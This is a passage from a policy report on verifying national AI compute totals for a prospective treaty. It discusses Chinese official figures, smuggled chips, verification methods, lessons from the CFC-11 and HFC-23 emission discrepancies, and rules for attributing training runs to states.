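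National totals can also include capacity that is only planned. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that a data centre campus in Inner Mongolia began operating in August with a "planned total capacity" of 2 gigawatts. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of about a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that would power about 2 million H100-equivalents. China's official total for September equals about 2.6 million H100s at 16 bits. Counting the campus at its planned size would add about three-quarters of that total for chips that may not arrive for years.

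Idle machines raise the opposite problem, because counting them makes a country look more active than it is. ServerNews reports that data centres in western China are standing idle and that operators struggle to sell their capacity. Such machines still belong in a compute stock, since a developer could start using them at short notice, but a government would have a reasonable-sounding case for leaving them out.

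A treaty that counted only training capacity would miss the chips that answer users' questions. Liu Wenqiang of the China Center for Information Industry Development expects this work to take up 85% of China's AI computing by 2030, according to Interfax. A state with that split could report only 15% of its stock and later move the rest to training.

### What outsiders count

The main alternative to official totals is Epoch AI's data on large clusters of AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses this data to estimate that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the clusters' measured performance and China about 15%.

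The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. It includes about half of Meta's, none of Apple's, and a larger share of governments' machines than of companies'. Adding one large cluster can noticeably shift the distribution. China's share appeared to reach about 40% in early 2022 before falling, and the paper doesn't settle whether this was real or a result of sparse data. The national shares for 2025 are probably more reliable, because they agreed with other evidence, but they aren't precise enough to decide a treaty threshold.

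Even with one dataset, the unit changes the comparison.

| Country or group | 16-bit exaflops | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 910 | 850,000 |
| China | 190 | 110,000 |
| European Union | 56 | 50,000 |

The American total is 4.8 times China's in exaflops but 7.7 times in H100-equivalents. (*Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives "almost 9 times", which matches neither.) The two ratios differ because Epoch AI takes each chip's speed in the shortest number format it supports and divides it by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip that equals an H100 at 16 bits but has no faster 8-bit mode therefore counts as half an H100. China's clusters evidently contain more such chips.

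Comparing these data with China's official total helps test both. If the dataset captures 10 to 20% of China's computing performance, as it does of the world's, China's total in March 2025 was between 950 and 1,900 exaflops. MIIT's total three months later was 788 exaflops. The official figure was therefore slightly low, if anything, although the dataset might well cover China better than the world average.

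ChinaTalk's estimate, which adds up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling and foreign cloud access, provides another check. In April 2026 it put China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague's separate estimate, based on demand for computing, was 2.8 million, though he says it involved a lot of guesswork and both could be wrong. ChinaTalk then thought that a third or more of the 2.7 million was rented abroad, which leaves less than 1.8 million in China. MIIT's March total converts to 1.9 million if China's chips resemble H100s, or 1.1 million if they resemble the Chinese clusters in Epoch AI's data. Neither comparison suggests gross exaggeration, but an error of 30% could go undetected.

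The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a worldwide total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents, estimated from chip sales using companies' accounts and analysts' estimates. China's official stock at the end of 2025 converts to about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, roughly 11% of that total. In Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026), a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts China's share of global computing at 21% and America's at 46%. He may have included general computing, which would partly explain why his American figure is far below Epoch AI's 75%.

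Counting cloud regions instead of performance distorts countries' shares of compute much more. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of 49 cloud regions with AI chips in the United States and China together and 52 in the rest of the world. The two countries therefore have just under half of the regions, but they have about 90% of the performance in the clusters Epoch AI records.

All these figures also age quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the new AI computing capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so even a carefully audited total could be badly out of date by the time the treaty body used it.

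### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled chips are the largest identifiable gap in governments' figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

It isn't clear whether MIIT's totals include these chips. A Chinese operator might report them to its own government, since the ban it evaded is American, or keep quiet to protect its suppliers. If the official total of about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 left them all out, the true stock was between 1.9 and 3.2 million, and the official total missed between 15% and 50% of it.

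Physical evidence covers only part of this range. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but $3 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give. Gomes describes an American prosecution of a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at the same price. Most of the estimated total therefore rests on inference about routes that investigators have documented less closely.

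Rented chips can also make totals differ, even when everyone records them correctly. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that a company operated Nvidia chips in Johor on behalf of Alibaba. Epoch AI's cluster data are organised by location, so they would count those chips as Malaysian. MIIT's total for China also appears to exclude them, since CGTN places more than 80% of the capacity in eight hubs inside China. ChinaTalk's total includes them because it covers the compute that Chinese companies can use.

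### When large numbers become a burden

China's compute totals come from officials who have reason to want them high. Speakers at a November 2026 conference called computing power one of the main measures of national strength, and the head of the National Data Administration said there that China ranked second in the world, according to VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc tăng cường tự chủ trong ngành công nghiệp điện toán* (2026). Provinces also compete, and the Jiangsu provincial government advertises its ranking in the title of *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026).

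China's national and provincial governments pair compute targets with investment. Guizhou province announced that its computing power had nearly tripled to 150 exaflops, along with a target of 190 and more than 22 billion yuan of investment in computing facilities (China Daily, 2026). The industry ministry, MIIT, has set a national target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing for 2030. Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) puts the planned investment in information infrastructure at 3.8 trillion yuan, about $534 billion. MIIT's earlier *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* set yearly targets for 2023 to 2025. MIIT also publishes the totals that show whether its own plans are working, which creates the risk of distortion described by Campbell's law.

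A treaty that gave heavier obligations to states with larger compute stocks would reverse these incentives. Suppose the threshold were 2 million H100-equivalents (an invented figure) and the treaty had no rule for converting exaflops into H100-equivalents. A state with China's September total of 2,592 exaflops could divide by the H100's 16-bit speed and get 2.6 million. If its chips resembled those in the Chinese clusters in Epoch AI's data, Epoch AI's method would give 1.5 million. The state would announce the higher number today but declare the lower one under the treaty. It could also defend leaving out idle machines, half-finished sites and anything it classified as general computing.

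The reasonable agreement between China's official totals and outside estimates is weak evidence of how China would report under a treaty. It suggests that Chinese officials can count chips fairly well and didn't wildly exaggerate when they were tempted to, but they have had no reason yet to report too few. The same would apply to any other government, including the American one, which would have to compile its first national total just as a high figure became a disadvantage.

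Institutions may stop reporting their compute when publicity starts to hurt them, as happened with the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the ranking, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese institutions used to take part enthusiastically but stopped submitting their most advanced machines as geopolitical tension and American export controls grew. Because the ranking was voluntary, they could withhold those machines instead of submitting false speeds. A treaty could make reporting compulsory, but governments might still narrow the definition of what must be reported or delay the figures.

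The best objection is that governments need honest totals for their own planning. The OECD blueprint recommends that every country work out how much AI compute it has, how much it needs and how it compares with others. China is trying to run its data centres as a national network. EqualOcean's *Computing power is productivity* reports that MIIT launched a project in February 2026 to create a "single ledger" of computing power. CGTN reports that a national platform for monitoring and directing computing work had connected about 1.37 million petaflops by the end of March, or 73% of the official total. If officials entered false figures, the platform would send work to chips that didn't exist, or leave real ones unused, and the electricity grid would expand in the wrong places.

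Accurate records are therefore likely to exist, but a government could plan with one set of figures and declare another. That would be risky in a system with over a thousand monitored data centres, because many people would know the real numbers. It would be easier to keep a few sensitive clusters off the platform. The platform also controls less compute than it monitors. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) says the platform could direct only 110,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, about 7% of the AI total. Planners can therefore tolerate errors in most of the remainder for now.

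A treaty body could ask governments for the records they use for planning. A government would find it much harder to understate its compute in a ledger that lists chips by site and model, and that grid planners already rely on, than in a total compiled for the treaty. Negotiators could also make understatement harder by settling on a number format for measuring compute and recording each state's published totals before they agree on a threshold. A government that had announced 2,592 exaflops could not easily declare half as much a year later unless it had changed its definitions.

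## Checking declared figures against independent evidence

A government's planning records can be wrong too, so a treaty body would also want evidence that doesn't come from the government. Environmental treaties are the best test of whether such evidence works, because they have relied on national self-reports for decades and scientists can check many of those reports by measuring the air.

### Coal and methane

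In 2015 China's statistics agency raised its figure for the country's 2012 coal use by about 600 million tonnes, or 17%. A 2013 economic census had found coal use that the routine statistics missed, especially at small companies. The agency also revised its figures back to 2000, so some of the errors had stood for about fifteen years. The census was a separate set of domestic records with a different purpose, so this case gives some support for asking governments for more than one kind of record.

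Methane reports can be far too low without anyone lying. Governments often calculate emissions by multiplying the amount of an activity, such as how much gas a country pumps, by a standard leakage factor. If that factor is too low, the reported total is too low from the first year. In 2022 the International Energy Agency, drawing partly on satellite readings and measurement campaigns, estimated that the energy sector's methane emissions were about 70% higher than official figures.

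### The secret production of CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that damages the ozone layer, and manufacturers once used it widely in insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing it by 2010, and they reported almost no production after 2006. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but these emissions should shrink as the gas left in the foam runs out.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that CFC-11 concentrations at remote stations fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. They calculated that emissions had risen from about 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year. Changes in air circulation could also have slowed the decline, and might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

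Two other signs pointed to new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern hemisphere, where most emissions originate, and the southern hemisphere grew by half. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, high CFC-11 readings began to coincide with high readings of other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to release gas about twice as fast as fifteen years earlier. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably producing CFC-11 without reporting it.

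It took about five years to expose the increase and another year to locate much of it. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations in South Korea and Japan close enough to detect emissions from the Chinese mainland. They traced an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year, at least 40 to 60% of the global rise, to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. They couldn't locate the rest because many regions have no suitable station nearby.

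The measurements couldn't identify the industry responsible either. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already pointed to Chinese foam makers, and that the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal factories. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen back to their pre-2013 level, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021).

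### The missing HFC-23

HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make the industrial gas HCFC-22, is a less encouraging case. Factories can burn HFC-23 instead of releasing it. In 2015 China and India, the main producers of HCFC-22, began ambitious programmes to cut HFC-23 emissions. In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated that global emissions should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017, but measurements showed that they had risen.

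Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required countries that ratify it to destroy the by-product HFC-23 as far as practicable. Yet *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* found that emissions in 2023 were five times the level reported for 2021.

The latest comparison is in *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), by the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). Countries reported by-product emissions of 1,003 tonnes in 2024. Adding every other known source gives a total of 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes, but atmospheric measurements imply about 14,000. TEAP can't explain the difference of roughly 10,000 tonnes and questions whether the countries' reports are complete.

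Countries also reported generating about 24,000 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024, so by their account only 4% escaped. If all of the missing gas came from the same factories, the share that escaped was about half.

Measurement error is unlikely to explain the gap between measured and expected emissions. *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two agreed well for more than twenty years, until a gap opened in 2015. It widened over the next three years, while a few developing countries reported destroying increasing amounts of the gas. Eastern China alone emitted about 5,600 tonnes in 2023, but China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. This difference explains only about 40% of the gap. All the regional estimates together account for 43% of the world's measured emissions, and there are no recent estimates for India, Russia or the United States.

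Independent evidence can prove that a total is wrong long before anyone can say whose figure to correct, even when there are few possible sources. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that a few chemical plants, about two dozen of them in China, probably produce most of the world's HFC-23, and that incinerators can destroy 99.9% of it cheaply. Yet eleven years after the gap opened, there is still no full explanation.

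### Declared and undeclared use

A treaty body for AI would lack two advantages that these scientists had. Wind mixes emissions from everywhere, so a few remote stations can measure the world's total without knowing where the gas came from. CFC-11 also stays in the air for more than fifty years on average, which leaves plenty of time to detect it. X's run lasts 21 weeks, and its model would be long out of date by the end of a five-year investigation.

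In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on self-reported compute in their AI rules, and that none has set up an independent technical way to verify it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), splits verification between the compute use that developers declare and the use that they don't. Each half has two parts.

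- X declares a run of 4×10^26 FLOP, and inspectors check that this run really produced the model.
- Inspectors check that the declared run and model comply with the rules, for example by testing whether the model can help with biological attacks.
- Inspectors check that X's declared chips did no other large job.
- Inspectors look for large clusters that nobody declared.

"Large" here means thousands of chips running for several months, so the checks would leave small projects alone.

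A verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a deliberate violator will exploit that part. If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a false declaration, a forbidden model or a secret job on declared chips, but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, their chance of catching a careful violator is about 30%.

Some metrics need less checking than others. For a metric based on chip stocks, inspectors have to count the declared chips and look for undeclared ones. If the metric is training FLOP, they also have to establish what the chips did. If the metric uses capability tests, they need proof that the developer submitted the right model.

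Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each layer is a group of similar methods that, if fully developed, could cover both declared and undeclared use without the other layers.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that the other side may not trust |
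| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much work the chips did, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistle-blower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
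| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Other states can't easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. The other three could probably be circumvented until much more research is done. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements because these sources are less robust.

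### Chip production and sales

The closest equivalent to measuring the whole atmosphere is counting all the chips that factories have made. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

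Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that further work would identify the owners of most of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Those chips would be only 5% of the total, but if they were all H100s, they could do X's run fifteen times in 21 weeks.

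Production records put an upper limit on the world's stock of chips, and sales records show who first bought them. Neither shows where a chip is now or what it has computed. Smuggling is a particular problem because it breaks the paper trail after the first sale. Barnett considers new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold, so tracking gets harder each year that governments wait.

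### Satellite images and electricity use

Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres that hold about 15% of the world's frontier chips. It looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more.

Cooling equipment is the main clue to a data centre on a satellite image. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. Cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

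X's run needs about 63 megawatts, so its data centre should be easy to see. Satellites can observe it without B's permission, which makes them useful if B is outside the treaty. But an image shows that a data centre exists and roughly how large it is, not how many chips are inside or who is using them.

Electricity records give a rough limit on how much the chips computed. X's 63,000 chips could perform about 8×10^26 FLOP in 21 weeks at their full rated speed, so a declaration of 4×10^26 is plausible. If X declared 1×10^26, inspectors could ask what the rest of the electricity was for.

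X could reply that the chips were answering users' questions, and a power meter alone couldn't show whether that was true. Ansari notes that power readings can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study says how often they would raise false alarms. Software that also uses data on network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95% accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

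### Registers and inspections

Counting chips on site requires very little technology. Scher and Thiergart say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspectors could start as soon as they had access to data centres. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. Later, servers around the world could check the rough location of new chips by timing their replies. This would reduce the need for visits, but it depends on the secret key inside each chip staying secure.

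A register that listed every chip would let the treaty body compare three figures: the number of chips manufacturers shipped to A, the number A's companies registered, and the number inspectors counted. The comparison could also reveal who was responsible for a discrepancy, which air measurements couldn't do for HFC-23. If a chip were missing, inspectors could question its last known owner.

A chip register shows only how many chips there are, so a treaty that counts training FLOP also needs records of how much they are used. Ansari rates cloud providers' billing records as usable now. These records could expose a developer that understated a training run on rented chips, but not one that used its own.

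Access is the main difficulty. Barnett points out that governments may not admit foreign inspectors to military data centres. A state could register every chip it had and still be unable to convince its rivals that it was hiding none.

### Whistle-blowers and interviews

Employees can reveal things that no count of hardware would show. Distillation looks like any other training from outside, so satellites, power meters and chip registers would not help detect it, but Y's engineers know where their data came from. They also know if their company deliberately reported a false figure.

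Scher and Thiergart expect whistle-blower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because a small and loyal group might keep a secret. Large training runs involve many people, which makes a secret harder to keep. But an employee who exposes a government project may be in danger at home, so a programme would have to protect its sources from their own state.

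Employees can also be mistaken or have a grudge against the company, so a treaty body would do better to use their reports to decide where to inspect than to change a state's total on their word. The CFC-11 case was similar, in that air measurements gave the size and location of the emissions while campaigners and journalists pointed to the industry.

### Checking what the chips computed

To verify a figure in training FLOP, inspectors have to account for the time the chips were running. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the data centre keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left for a forbidden run.

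X's 63,000 chips provide about 3.3 million chip-weeks in a year, of which its declared run takes 1.3 million. If inspectors can confirm that another 1.5 million went on answering users' questions, about 450,000 chip-weeks remain unexplained, enough for 1.4×10^26 FLOP at half the rated speed. That is nearly the 1.5×10^26 FLOP by which A exceeds the treaty's threshold, so even a well-documented data centre could leave A's tier in doubt.

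One way to verify an entry is to repeat part of the training run. X would hand over the model as it stood at two points during training, along with the data and code used between them, and inspectors would check that repeating those steps gave the same result. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak X's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to achieve.

Confidential computing, a hardware feature, could reduce the risk of leaks by letting inspectors run an agreed test on a model without seeing the model, and without the developer seeing the test. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. However, Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat current versions.

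Repeating declared work could also help detect distillation, because Y would have to hand over its real training data. If the data included millions of answers in the style of X's model, inspectors would have good reason to ask about them. They still might not be able to prove where the answers came from, since a text contains no record of which model produced it.

The most direct solution would be a secure meter in each chip that counts its operations. H100s already have counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can access them, so they would be weak evidence against a determined state. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

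### The objection that AI leaves no plume

The environmental cases are a better guide to checking the equipment behind a training run than to checking the computation itself. Scientists found CFC-11 and HFC-23 in the air, and computation emits nothing comparable. But a frontier run needs a large data centre that gives off a great deal of heat, and its chips come from a handful of factories, so X could not easily hide 63,000 chips and 63 megawatts.

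HFC-23 is a reason not to rely too heavily on this reply. It also comes from a small number of factories, and scientists can reliably measure the world's total, but the declared figures still don't match that measurement. A treaty would need agreed steps for handling such mismatches. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to focused investigations and more intrusive checks, and if necessary temporarily shutting down the suspect cluster.

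The reply also gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. A data centre with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites reliably detect. At half its rated speed, it performs roughly 1.6×10^26 FLOP in a year, so it would need two and a half years for X's run. Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, the same data centre could start a year from now and train an equally capable model in about ten months.

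Secure on-chip meters may arrive too late to solve the problem. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take at least five and a half years to become widespread. If efficiency tripled every year until then, a model as capable as X's would need only about 150 H100s for 21 weeks, and nothing visible from outside would reveal the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before the other checks do. But they point out that if a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory on, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. That search would be much easier while dangerous training still needed data centres that satellites could see.

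## Whose total an activity counts towards: territory, owner, developer or user

Even if inspectors proved exactly how much compute X's run took, the treaty would still need a rule for which state's total it counts towards. The three-state example uses a territorial rule, which is the only reason X can take A out of the heavy tier by moving or splitting its run. A treaty could use any of four rules.

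- Territory: a run counts towards the state where the chips stand. If chips in several states did the work, each state's total includes the operations on its own chips.
- Owner: a run counts towards the state where the company that owns the chips has its headquarters, wherever the chips are and whoever rents them.
- Developer: a run counts towards the state where the company that trains the model has its headquarters.
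- User: the treaty divides a run's FLOP among states in proportion to how much their people use the finished model.

Faivre and Cen describe a similar choice for AI taxes, which a government could charge to developers, companies that deploy models or data centre owners. They suggest considering who should bear the burden, whom the government can most easily charge, and whether the choice creates the right incentives. In a treaty the incentives matter most, because those covered will look for the cheapest way around whichever rule the negotiators pick.

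### The example under each rule

Applying the owner and user rules requires more facts, which are invented. A cloud company based in C owns the data centre in B where X rents chips. People in A account for 70% of the use of X's model, people in B for 10% and people in C for 20%. Every other model is used only in its home state.

The table gives the totals of A, B and C, in that order and in units of 10^26 FLOP, and then the state with heavy duties. The threshold is still 3.5.

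| Case | Territory | Owner | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X trains in A | 5 / 0.5 / 0.8 (A) | 5 / 0.5 / 0.8 (A) | 5 / 0.5 / 0.8 (A) | 3.8 / 0.9 / 1.6 (A) |
| X trains in B | 1 / 4.5 / 0.8 (B) | 1 / 0.5 / 4.8 (C) | 5 / 0.5 / 0.8 (A) | 3.8 / 0.9 / 1.6 (A) |
| X trains half in A, half in B | 3 / 2.5 / 0.8 (none) | 3 / 0.5 / 2.8 (none) | 5 / 0.5 / 0.8 (A) | 3.8 / 0.9 / 1.6 (A) |
| X trains in A, Y distils X's model | 5 / 0.5 / 1.0 (A) | 5 / 0.5 / 1.0 (A) | 5 / 0.5 / 1.0 (A) | 3.8 / 0.9 / 1.8 (A) |

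The owner rule gives the oddest result. When X trains in B, in a data centre owned by a company from C, C gets the heavy duties, although the run did not take place in C and no developer there was involved. If a company from A owned the data centre, the run would stay in A's total and X would gain nothing by moving. X would therefore choose a data centre by its owner's nationality.

The developer rule stops both relocation and splitting, because X is based in A wherever its chips are. It would also count the training that Chinese companies do in Johor towards China's total rather than Malaysia's, which better reflects who controls the models.

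None of the four rules counts the compute that a distilled model inherits from the original. When X trains a model in A and Y distils it, C's total is at most 1.8×10^26 FLOP under any of them, and adding the inherited compute would be a separate correction. Under the user rule, distillation can even lower C's total. If everyone in C switches from X's model to Y's copy, C no longer gets a share of X's training run, and its total falls from 1.6×10^26 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP. A's total rises from 3.8×10^26 to 4.5×10^26 FLOP, although nothing has changed in A.

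### New ways around the rules

Under the owner rule, X can make the run count towards B without moving anything, by selling its chips in A to a leasing company in B and renting them back.

Under the developer rule, X could set up a subsidiary in B and have it do the training. The treaty can prevent this by counting the training where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The American rule of November 2026 uses the same test to determine who is using a chip. X could then move the parent's headquarters. Relocating its staff would be very difficult, but moving only its legal seat might not be. American companies have moved theirs to Ireland for tax reasons while their managers stayed in the United States. A better test would be where most of the developer's researchers work or where its managers make the main decisions.

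A separate company is harder to deal with. X could invest in a start-up in B, let it train the model, and then buy a licence to use that model. If X directed the work, the treaty could count it as X's own. If X held 30% of the shares and the start-up had other customers, somebody would have to decide whether the start-up was really independent.

The user rule is the easiest to escape, because X only has to find more customers abroad. If A's share of use falls from 70% to 60%, A's total drops to 3.4×10^26 FLOP and A leaves the heavy tier. A free trial for people in other countries might be enough to cause this. The figures also come late, because nobody knows who will use a model until after its release, and they may never be available if X publishes the model's parameters.

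The developer rule looks like the best single choice for training runs. Its weaknesses are limited to a few disputes about corporate structure, whereas the territorial rule fails whenever a developer rents chips abroad.

### Territorial and consumption-based carbon totals

Governments have faced a similar choice over carbon. When countries report their emissions to the United Nations, they count what they emit within their own territory. The main alternative is the consumption-based accounting that Eskander and Fankhauser used in their study of climate laws:

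consumption-based total = territorial emissions − emissions from making exports + emissions from making imports

Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes, 20 million of them from making exports, and making its imports emits 35 million tonnes elsewhere. Its consumption-based total is 115 million. If it closes a steelworks that served its own market and imports the same steel from an equally dirty plant, its territorial total falls but its consumption-based total stays the same. Aichele and Felbermayr conclude from their study of the Kyoto Protocol that a country's domestic emissions are a poor measure of its overall effect on the climate.

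Consumption-based totals need much more data, because a product's emissions include those of its suppliers and their suppliers. Economists calculate them with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other:

carbon in imports = e × (I − B)^−1 × q

Here q lists the imports from each industry, e is each industry's emissions per euro of output, B is the table of purchases per euro of output, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up the whole chain of suppliers. Suppose €1 of steel takes €0.20 of electricity to make, and €1 of electricity takes €0.10 of steel. If the steel industry emits 1 kg of carbon dioxide per euro of output and the power industry emits 3 kg, importing €1 of steel accounts for about 1.63 kg, compared with 1 kg if suppliers are ignored.

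Aichele and Felbermayr cover 40 countries and 12 industries. Tracing suppliers within each exporting country therefore takes forty 12-by-12 tables, or 5,760 entries, while tracing them across borders takes one 480-by-480 table, or 230,400 entries. Both methods require new tables for each year. Another dataset covered 113 regions from 1990 to 2008, but its compilers had source input-output data for only three of those years and interpolated the rest.

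The user rule is the AI equivalent. It would need less data, because there are far fewer frontier models than traded goods. But it has a version of the supplier problem. If a company in C builds a tutoring app on X's model and sells it in B, X sees a customer in C, and only the app company knows the users are in B.

Consumption-based totals haven't replaced territorial ones, and a lack of data is probably not the main reason. Germany can order a cement works in Germany to cut its emissions but not one in Morocco, so a consumption-based total would make it answerable for emissions it doesn't control. Its total would also depend on Moroccan statistics. Countries that import a lot of carbon would have higher totals, and many of them are rich and have a lot of influence over the rules. Negotiators can also fail to agree on any rule, as happened with fuel for international flights and shipping,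 which countries report separately and which counts towards no national total.

### The EU's border carbon charge

The EU kept its territorial accounts and added a charge on some imports. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) makes importers pay for the emissions from producing certain goods abroad, at the price that European producers pay for allowances. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists the covered goods as aluminium, cement, electricity, fertilisers, hydrogen, and iron and steel. A steelmaker that moves production out of Europe therefore doesn't avoid the carbon price on the steel it still sells there.

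From October 2023, importers only had to report emissions. Charging began on 1 January 2026, but nobody has paid yet. Importers will pay by buying certificates, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide. According to SteelOrbis' *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, the certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027, and importers must hand in those for 2026 by the end of September 2027. SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* puts the third-quarter price at €82.32, up from about €75 in each of the first two quarters. An importer that bought 1,000 tonnes of steel in the third quarter, with 2 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel, will owe €164,640, minus an adjustment for the free allowances that European producers still get and any carbon price already paid abroad.

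An importer without verified emissions figures must use the default value the Commission sets for that product and country. Eurometal's *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch* describes mark-ups on these values, generally 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. A default of 2 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel therefore becomes 2.2 in 2026 and 2.6 from 2028. Because the values differ between countries, a company can rearrange its supply chain to qualify for a lower one. The Commission's proposal would class artificial arrangements of this kind as circumvention.

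It is too early to measure how much leakage the charge prevents, so most of the evidence comes from models. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) combined 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. The average leakage rate was 14% without a border charge and 6% with one. With the other assumptions held constant, the charge lowered the rate by 6 percentage points. The fuel market probably explains much of the remaining leakage, since a charge on imported steel doesn't stop foreign power stations from burning cheaper coal.

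For AI, the equivalent would be a condition on selling models in treaty states, as the EU's AI Act already imposes. This is harder to enforce than a condition on steel, because customs officers can stop a shipment, while a model crosses the border as a file or as answers over the internet. Lancieri and colleagues compare the problem with online gambling, which companies have long offered in places that ban it. Governments can block the websites, but this is difficult and has side effects. X would be easier to control than a gambling site, because it wants large companies in A as customers and they would not risk buying an illegal model. The condition would not affect a developer that only wanted to use its model itself.

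### Sending clean goods to Europe

A border charge also gives exporters a reason to send their cleanest goods to Europe and the rest elsewhere, a practice known as resource shuffling. Suppose a steelmaker has two plants that each produce 1 million tonnes a year. One emits 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the other emits 2.5. If the steelmaker used to send Europe half of each plant's output, producing those exports emitted 1.5 million tonnes. If it now supplies Europe entirely from the clean plant, that figure falls to 0.5 million and the charge falls by two-thirds, but the two plants together still emit 3 million tonnes.

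Sandbag's *The EU CBAM a two way street to climate integrity* (2025) also says that shuffling does not reduce emissions. It adds that some exporters could even earn more than before, because the charge raises steel prices in Europe while shuffling keeps their costs down.

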